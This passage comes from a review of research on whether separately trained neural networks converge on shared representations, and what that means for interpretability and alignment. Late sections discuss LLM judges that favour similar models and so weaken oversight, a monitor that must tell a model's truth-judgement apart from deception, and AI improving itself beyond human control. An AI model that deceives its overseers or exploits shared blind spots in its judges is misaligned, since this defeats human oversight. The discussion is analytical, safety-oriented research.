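where *z* is a hidden state, *μ* is a model's average state, *R* is the Procrustes rotation and *s* is a single number that matches the overall spread. The study covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, Cheng and colleagues kept only facts that both models could recall. They fitted the rotation on fewer than 5,000 of these, picked the layers on a second set, and measured success on subjects from neither.

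| State put into the recipient | Answer changes as intended (median) | Range over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own state for "France" | 55% | 44–65% |
| The donor's state, rotated | 41% | 34–46% |
| Controls, such as random or shuffled rotations | – | at most 2.2% |

The 55% is the sensible baseline, because replacing a state often fails even when the replacement comes from the same model. Against that baseline, a rotated state does about three quarters as well as a native one. More flexible maps rarely helped. Ordinary linear regression and a small neural network each did significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. Rotations could also be chained. Going from model A to model C through model B kept a median of 99% of the direct route's accuracy. A version restricted to 256 directions per model kept 74%.

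This is the best evidence so far that separately trained language models can use one another's representations. But the donor supplied only the subject, France, and the answer "Paris" came from the recipient's own weights. The experiment therefore shows that the models encode *which country* in compatible ways, which is a narrower finding than a shared body of knowledge. All 12 models also learned from text, much of it probably the same text, so the result provides little evidence about convergence across modalities.

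### Rotating steering vectors

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared how internal states affect output in models of different modalities. For every word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that point or later in the text. To find this direction, they averaged the effect of small changes at that layer on the final layer over many contexts, then traced the word's output vector back through that average.

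Across 23 language models from five families, the kernels of these word directions had a chance-corrected CKA of 0.78 in the later layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Combining random layers with each model's trained output vectors gave 0.57, so much of the similarity comes from those vectors, and the rest comes from training the layers.

They then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to move the directions for 300 other words between models. Pushing a model toward "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they checked whether a rotated vector had the same side effects on 2,499 other words as the receiving model's own vector. The rank correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, so the rotation did 92% as well. That figure compares two ways of moving a vector and doesn't mean that a moved vector works 92% as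 well as the receiving model's own.

Most of the remaining gap closed when Murphy and Brostow allowed for how widely each model's vectors spread in each direction. A theory from Bangachev and colleagues would explain this. They propose that every item has a few attributes, and that each network represents an item by adding up one direction per attribute, with weights that differ between networks. If so, items that share many attributes are neighbours in every good model, but the wider geometry varies with the weights, and a rotation can't correct for that.

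With images, the outcome depends heavily on the receiving model. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between a text-only language model's representations of "elephant" and "dog", rotated it, and added it to the image patches inside Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant when shown a dog. When they changed the patches in only one half of a picture of two dogs, it usually reported the new animal only in that half. They repeated the test with SDXL, which generates images from text, and with 19 image classifiers that had learned from pictures and class numbers, without any text.

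| Vector moved | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to Qwen3-VL | New object reported | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language model to SDXL | New object drawn | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to classifier | Rise in log odds of the class | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Classifier to language model | Rise in log odds of the word | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

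Qwen3-VL and the text encoders in SDXL learned from captioned images, so their training had already done much to join the two modalities. The classifiers are the real test, and there the rotated vector had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own vector. It still raised the target class's log odds by 3.1, making that class about 20 times likelier relative to the others, and all 437 pairs of models showed a positive effect in both directions. But two thirds of the rise was shared by closely related classes, and the target beat all of its close relatives in only 47% of tests, against 29% by chance. The best linear map did hardly better, so the effect is weak because the models have little in common, not because the map was restricted to rotations.

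Even this limited match may come partly from human labelling. The classifiers were not trained on text, but people chose the 1,000 classes from a dictionary of English nouns and sorted the photographs into them. Self-supervised vision models showed no match. When Murphy and Brostow attached a simple classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, the neighbour score with language models was 0.140, below the 0.174 for networks with random layers, and it fell as the models grew.

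Yet the 2024 paper found that DINOv2's activations do resemble those of language models, so two models can represent the same inputs as similar even when their internal directions have different effects. The negative result could also reflect how DINOv2 was tested. As a self-supervised model, it has no word or class outputs to push toward, and the added classifier is a poor substitute for an output that the whole network was trained to produce.

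### When training pairs force a match

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, give conditions under which separately trained networks must end up a rotation apart. Their theorem covers *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), networks that learn from pairs of related inputs. Training pulls the two vectors of a pair together, while a second term stops the network from giving every input the same vector. The theorem makes four assumptions:

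- The world has a finite number of states, and each modality is a one-to-one observation of them.
- Training pairs link the same states equally often in every modality.
- Each network reaches the best possible solution, with unlimited data.
- That solution is unique apart from rotations.

The proof uses the same relabelling as the 2024 argument from PMI. If we replace every picture and every sentence with the state it records, the image network and the text network have exactly the same training problem, so their solutions can differ only by a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove the uniqueness condition for JEPAs whose vector entries must be uncorrelated and equally variable, provided there is a clear cut-off between the directions a network keeps and those it drops. They assume the condition holds for the training objective in their own experiments.

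Real records also contain details unrelated to the scene, such as the wording of a caption or the angle of a photograph, so the choice of training pairs matters. Two people's captions for one picture share the scene but not the wording, so training on them does not reward encoding the wording. Two copies of one caption with different words hidden share both, so a network trained on them may use part of its vector for the wording, and no rotation can match that part to anything in an image. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction, the usual training of language models, resembles the second case because it pairs the start of a document with its own continuation. They prove that its loss has the form of a JEPA, but they argue only informally that this leads to a poor match with images.

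They tested the idea with a text network of 109 million parameters, trained on texts attached to web images, with texts for the same image paired. On the 2024 Wikipedia test against DINOv2, this network scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. The same network trained by next-token prediction needed 900 million samples, about 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. Each paired sample contained three texts, so next-token prediction used about 14 times as much text. After 900 million samples, the paired network reached 0.184, above the 0.154 of Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. Another run with a different setting reached only 0.121.

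The paired network's higher score may come partly from extra information rather than from its training method. It learns which texts describe the same image, which ordinary text doesn't reveal. Two of the three texts per image also came from a captioning system that uses CLIP to process images, so they draw indirectly on paired images and text. Replacing those captions with machine paraphrases of the original web text lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. But the next-token network was trained on the same captions, so their content can't explain its lower score. In a smaller experiment, showing a next-token network two captions of the same picture together only raised its score from 0.042 to 0.043, while the paired network scored 0.062. No experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly, since DINOv2 learns from crops of a single photograph.

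These results make scale look less like the cause of convergence. More data brought both networks closer to DINOv2, but a small network with suitable pairs came closer than a huge one without them. Scale may help language models mainly by compensating for pairs that mix the scene with the wording. That would also fit the finding that newer language models outperform older ones on benchmarks without coming closer to DINOv2, because better reasoning does not particularly require a model to discard wording.

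Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction fixes a language model's vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which needn't preserve the kernel. For instance, sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*, *y*) leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), raising their inner product from 0 to 1. Yet rotations, which do preserve the kernel, work well for mapping one language model's vectors to another's. Murphy and Brostow point out that these models rescale each state to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. Only rotations and uniform scaling are compatible with that step, so each model's angles have a definite meaning. Why two models should have similar angles remains open, and Murphy and Brostow offer the Platonic hypothesis as a conjecture.

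### Languages with a common upper grammar

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, look for the explanation in the structure of the data. They built pairs of artificial languages in which every sentence is generated as a tree. An abstract symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on down to the words. The two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols for the lower ones. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same upper tree, which represents meaning, but different wording.

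The best way to predict the next word in such languages is known. It works upward from the words to the abstract symbols, then back down to the next word. If a network's layers carry out these steps in order, the first and last layers handle the rules specific to one language, and the middle layers handle the rules the languages share. The representations of translations should then be most similar in the middle layers, as they are in real multilingual models. Even there the similarity should be partial, because the network has to keep the low-level details to produce the next word. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in eight-layer networks trained on the artificial languages, including networks that had each learned only one of the two.

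In this account, the networks need enough data to become similar because they learn the rules from the bottom up. With too few sentences, they never reach the levels that the languages share. Once they reach those levels, similarity appears, and its limit depends on how much of the grammar the languages share.

The theory also predicts that if each layer carries old details forward alongside newly computed information, then removing whatever can be predicted from the previous layer should make a sentence and its translation look more alike. This held across most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, for English paired with Romanian and with Polish. Doshi and colleagues suggest that pictures and captions are related in the same way as two languages, but they tested only text.

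Their last result shows that a network's representations of two languages can have similar geometry without sharing coordinates. For example, a network might place the English words for red and green lights at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Polish words at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two kernels are identical, but a simple rule that works in English, "red if the first entry is large", fails in Polish. Doshi and colleagues fitted rules of this kind on one artificial language and applied them to the other. With no mixed-language sentences in the training data, the rules did not carry over, however much data the network had seen and however similar the geometry had become. With mixed sentences, the rules did carry over, and the amount of data needed was inversely proportional to the amount of mixing, so half as much mixing required about twice as many sentences.

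## Universal features and natural abstractions in alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside them. Both fields had their own version of the convergence idea before 2024. Interpretability researchers call theirs *universality*, the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits. The alignment version is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that the world itself favours certain summaries and that many kinds of learner will find them.

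### Features and circuits

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality as the last of three "speculative claims" about neural networks. The first is that the basic units of a network are *features*, directions in a layer's vector space that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second is that the network's weights connect features into *circuits*, which carry out small computations. One circuit in an image classifier detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then feeds both into units that respond to either. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

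Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had found curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four image classifiers, but such low-level features are the most likely to recur. They also warned that correlation can mislead, because a fur detector and a dog detector respond to many of the same photographs. If universality is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to every model. If it's mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and hope that those models stop changing.

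Universality requires more than matching kernels. If two models had identical kernels, every direction in one would have a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs, but the models might compute it with different circuits. Real kernels match only partly, so any particular feature in one model may have no counterpart in the other. Two models could also share all their features and still have different kernels, for instance if one gives more weight to colour and the other to shape.

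### Natural latents

John Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) starts with the world rather than with neural networks. To predict how a gas will affect the rest of a machine, we need its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth hypothesizes that most systems have a similarly short summary of everything about them that is relevant far away. He also hypothesizes that these summaries are the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

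Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of this precise. A *latent* is a variable that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain its observations. It is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, the separate observations are independent of one another.
- **Redundancy:** each observation alone is enough to work out the latent.

Temperature is a natural latent for two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium. It mediates between them, because once we know the temperature, knowing about the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict the molecules in the other. We can also work out the temperature from either chunk, because both have the same one. The complete state of one chunk would mediate too, but it isn't a natural latent, because we can't work it out from the other chunk.

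Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two chunks but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. The temperature can be determined from either chunk, so it is information the chunks share. Bob's latent accounts for everything the chunks share, so it must contain the temperature. This is guaranteed only for natural latents, because Bob could use the full state of either chunk as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each chunk alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

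Unlike the 2024 argument from co-occurrence, this argument doesn't need one-to-one observations. If the caption for a red light is just "a traffic light", the colour fails the redundancy condition, but the presence of a traffic light still passes both conditions, so the argument holds without the colour. On this account, we would expect vision and language models to agree on whatever pictures and captions both reveal, which fits the coarse match between the models better than a claim about whole kernels does.

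However, the theorem doesn't explain that match, because it assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the same observations, and a text-only model makes no predictions about pictures. It also guarantees only that some function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, and that function might be far more complicated than a rotation. Some sets of observations have no natural latent. How often real learners end up with natural latents is an empirical question, and Wentworth and Lorell cite the 2024 paper as part of their evidence on it. The two hypotheses therefore don't support each other independently.

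### Two autoencoders, one model

To test universality directly, researchers need a list of each model's features. Single neurons make a poor list because many respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To look for a better list, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's vectors from a much larger set of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once.

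Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two runs as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the directions that detect it in the two runs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and the directions that write it back did too. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the runs shared 42% of about 33,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

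Some of the features found in only one run were sensible. Both runs had a feature for percent signs, but only one had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Shared features were easier to describe in words on average, though many unshared ones were easy to describe too.

The model was the same in both runs, so the disagreement came from the autoencoders. This makes comparisons across models hard to interpret, because two autoencoders could find different features in two models that work identically. Autoencoders can also produce false agreement. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier study matched features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 partly because all the autoencoders had started from the same random seed. Training one autoencoder on several models at once can recover shared directions, but it doesn't test whether separate analyses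 would have found them.

The amount of disagreement depends on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. Older autoencoders, which penalise total activity instead of allowing a fixed number of active features, were more consistent, and previous studies of GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of features were shared. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with longer feature lists. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

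### What 162 vision models have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared models without using autoencoders. They ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through 162 vision models and made a table of the similarities between photographs for each model. They broke each table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more, which might be high for all pictures of food, or for everything with a striped texture. They measured a dimension's universality as its average agreement with its counterparts in the other 161 models, corrected for chance.

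The universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same model agree at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions reached only 64% of that level. When people looked at the top photographs for a sample of 1,059 dimensions, they found no pattern in 78% of the least universal ones, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most of the universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning, for example as animals or household goods.

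This is good news for interpretability, but it doesn't support the 2024 account of why models converge. A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its number of parameters (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). Architecture and training set size made no significant difference either. The two results don't directly contradict each other, though, because the 2024 paper used the number of tasks a model can solve, which is a broader measure than accuracy on one benchmark.

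The training task did matter among networks with the same architecture and training images. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the least universal. All of these networks scored well below the typical model. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored about half as high as networks trained on varied objects. Narrow training evidently leaves models with less in common, as the multitask hypothesis predicts.

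Model-specific dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity table as universal ones. A catalogue of the universal dimensions would therefore describe the part of a vision model that is easiest to interpret but omit a large part of its geometry.

### The same picture from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) explore whether two networks can behave identically and have nothing similar inside, using networks that each draw a single picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. We can also draw each neuron's output as a picture.

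The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" images by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with an equivalent architecture and random starting weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method. The two pictures look the same. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured* (one idea is split into separate copies) and *entangled* (unrelated things affect each other).

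Kumar and colleagues found the same disorder when they looked along the main directions of variation instead of at single neurons, and when they moved the weights in random directions. This counts against the objection that the trained network has the same features in rotated form.

The example refutes the idea that identical behaviour guarantees similar internals, but it is weaker evidence against convergence among large models. A network that draws one picture has only one task, while the 2024 paper attributes convergence to the pressure of many tasks. Two networks trained by gradient descent might also be fractured in similar ways, which this comparison doesn't test. Kumar and colleagues offer hints of fracture in language models. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and they acknowledge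 that such failures are harder to find in larger models, though they argue that the internal fractures could remain.

### What convergence would do for alignment

The most practical hope is that findings about one model would carry over to the next. Olah and colleagues reported spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, work that researchers would rather not repeat for every new model. The best support for this hope is that researchers have successfully transferred hidden states and steering vectors between language models. But a rotation can move the representation of "France" from one model to another without anyone knowing how either model encodes it. The rotation would let researchers reuse an explanation only after they had found one.

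Models that agree broadly may still differ on the distinctions that matter for safety. For example, a monitor might need to separate a model's judgement that a statement is true from its judgement that the user will believe it. The two judgements usually coincide, so two models could agree about almost every statement and still differ on this distinction. This objection is weaker for two language models, which match each other much better than they match vision models. But the best-measured transfers between language models involved countries, authors and everyday words, which are easier to tell apart than these two judgements.

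A more ambitious hope is that AI systems will have human concepts, so that we can find a model's concepts of the things people value and make those things its goals. Wentworth notes that people care about trees, cars and other people rather than arrangements of particles. If an AI system has the same concepts, it becomes much easier to specify what we want.

However, models can agree with one another without agreeing with us. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that the dimensions of one image network depended more on visual appearance than those behind human judgements, and that several other networks, including CLIP, had the same bias. But Mahner and colleagues found that a model's more universal dimensions were modestly better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The more universal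 half was correct 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest and 33% for guessing.

Moral concepts may be a harder case than concepts of objects. In the discussion under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader argued that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, whereas the concept of justice also depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history. Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another, so pointing roughly at one is enough to identify it. This helps with natural concepts but doesn't show that justice is one. A language model probably learns the human concept of justice anyway, because it needs the concept to predict what people write. But it would then have learned the concept from human data, so we couldn't assume that a system trained on something else would learn it too.

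A model can also represent a value accurately without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand honesty and still deceive people. Wentworth claims only that natural abstractions are the inputs to human values, the things those values are about. Finding them in a model would help developers specify a goal and check for it, but developers would still have to train the model to pursue it. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's research programme, also questions how much the programme contributes to alignment.

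### Shared mistakes

Similarity between models can also make them less safe, because developers increasingly use one language model to grade or train another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Accurate models agree often merely because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

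$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each wrong answer.

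Across 130 language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, the similarity score rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Models acting as judges also favoured models similar to themselves. One Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges still showed this favouritism after allowing for accuracy. A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more if the two made different mistakes.

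These are correlations, and the models are from 2024 or earlier. They also concern the models' answers, not their internals, and the skull networks show that networks can produce the same output with different internals. But oversight depends on the answers. A judge with the same blind spot as the model it grades will pass the error whether or not their representations match. Developers who rely on convergence to make interpretability easier therefore have a reason to keep their overseers different from the systems they oversee.

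### Does convergence limit self-improvement?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) draws a much more optimistic conclusion. Trask argues that if networks keep arriving at the same "neurons", training gathers concepts that already exist in the world, as an oil rig gathers oil. A rig can become more efficient, but the supply of oil is limited. AI capability should therefore rise quickly for a while and then level off, which would reduce the risk, feared by some researchers, that AI systems will improve themselves repeatedly until they are far beyond human control.

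Trask suggests that 99.99% of training may go to rediscovering old neurons, but that figure isn't based on a measurement. The evidence is the state-swapping experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which can't support the claim. Rotated states worked less well than native ones, so the experiment doesn't show that models have the same neurons. It also used only facts that both models could recall, so it can't show how much one model knows that the other doesn't.

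A deeper problem with the argument is that even if the world contains a finite number of concepts, the limit could be far above human ability. Capability also depends on more than concepts. Two chess players can see the same pieces and threats in a position, yet one can calculate much further ahead. Similarly, newer language models improved at mathematics and logic without their representations becoming more similar to those of vision models.

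Trask reasonably argues that if parts of one model work in another, developers could save money by reusing them instead of training from scratch. But cheaper training would speed up progress in the near term, as Trask expects, and rapid progress is what worries people concerned about self-improvement. A later plateau would do little to reassure them if control had already failed.

### Convergence on what?

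*Reality and Practice* accepts the experiments and mathematics behind the hypothesis but rejects the reference to Plato in its name. A kernel contains only relations between inputs, and the endpoint in the 2024 derivation is a table of how often things occur together, so neither requires an ideal object behind the data. The paper draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy to treat categories as useful groupings that people maintain through their practices, and the geometry that models share as a snapshot of those practices, which keep changing.

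Red lights occur with stopped cars because people made a rule and mostly follow it. A network that learns this pattern has learned a fact about human practice. The data are also selective, since cameras mostly record objects of a size that people can see. Models could converge on the regularities in such records without converging on a description that a very different observer would share.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a different difficulty, which would remain even with perfect data. If an internal state responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, it could represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A second model with the same pattern of responses doesn't help, because both readings fit both models equally well. On the account that Landau and Keren favour,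 the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for, so researchers would have to trace how the state contributes to success and failure at a task. State-swapping experiments come closer to this than kernel comparisons do, because they show a second network using the state.

Defenders can reply that the hypothesis doesn't require a realm of ideal forms. In the 2024 paper, "reality" means the events that produce the data, including human practices. Wentworth similarly concedes in his work on natural abstractions that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural once influential agents use it, because it then helps predict things elsewhere. This reply answers the charge of mysticism but weakens the hypothesis. If reality includes whatever people happen to do and record, convergence among today's models doesn't show that a system trained on very different records would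 converge with them.

Some evidence suggests that the shared structure doesn't come only from human culture. Mahner and colleagues used each model's dimensions to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques looking at the same kinds of photographs. Models with more universal dimensions predicted it better (a correlation of 0.74), and the universal half of a model's dimensions did better than the other half. Macaques don't have human language, so language can't be the whole source of the shared structure. But their eyes and brains are much like ours, and people took the photographs, so the result doesn't show whether the structure comes from the world or from the way primates see it.
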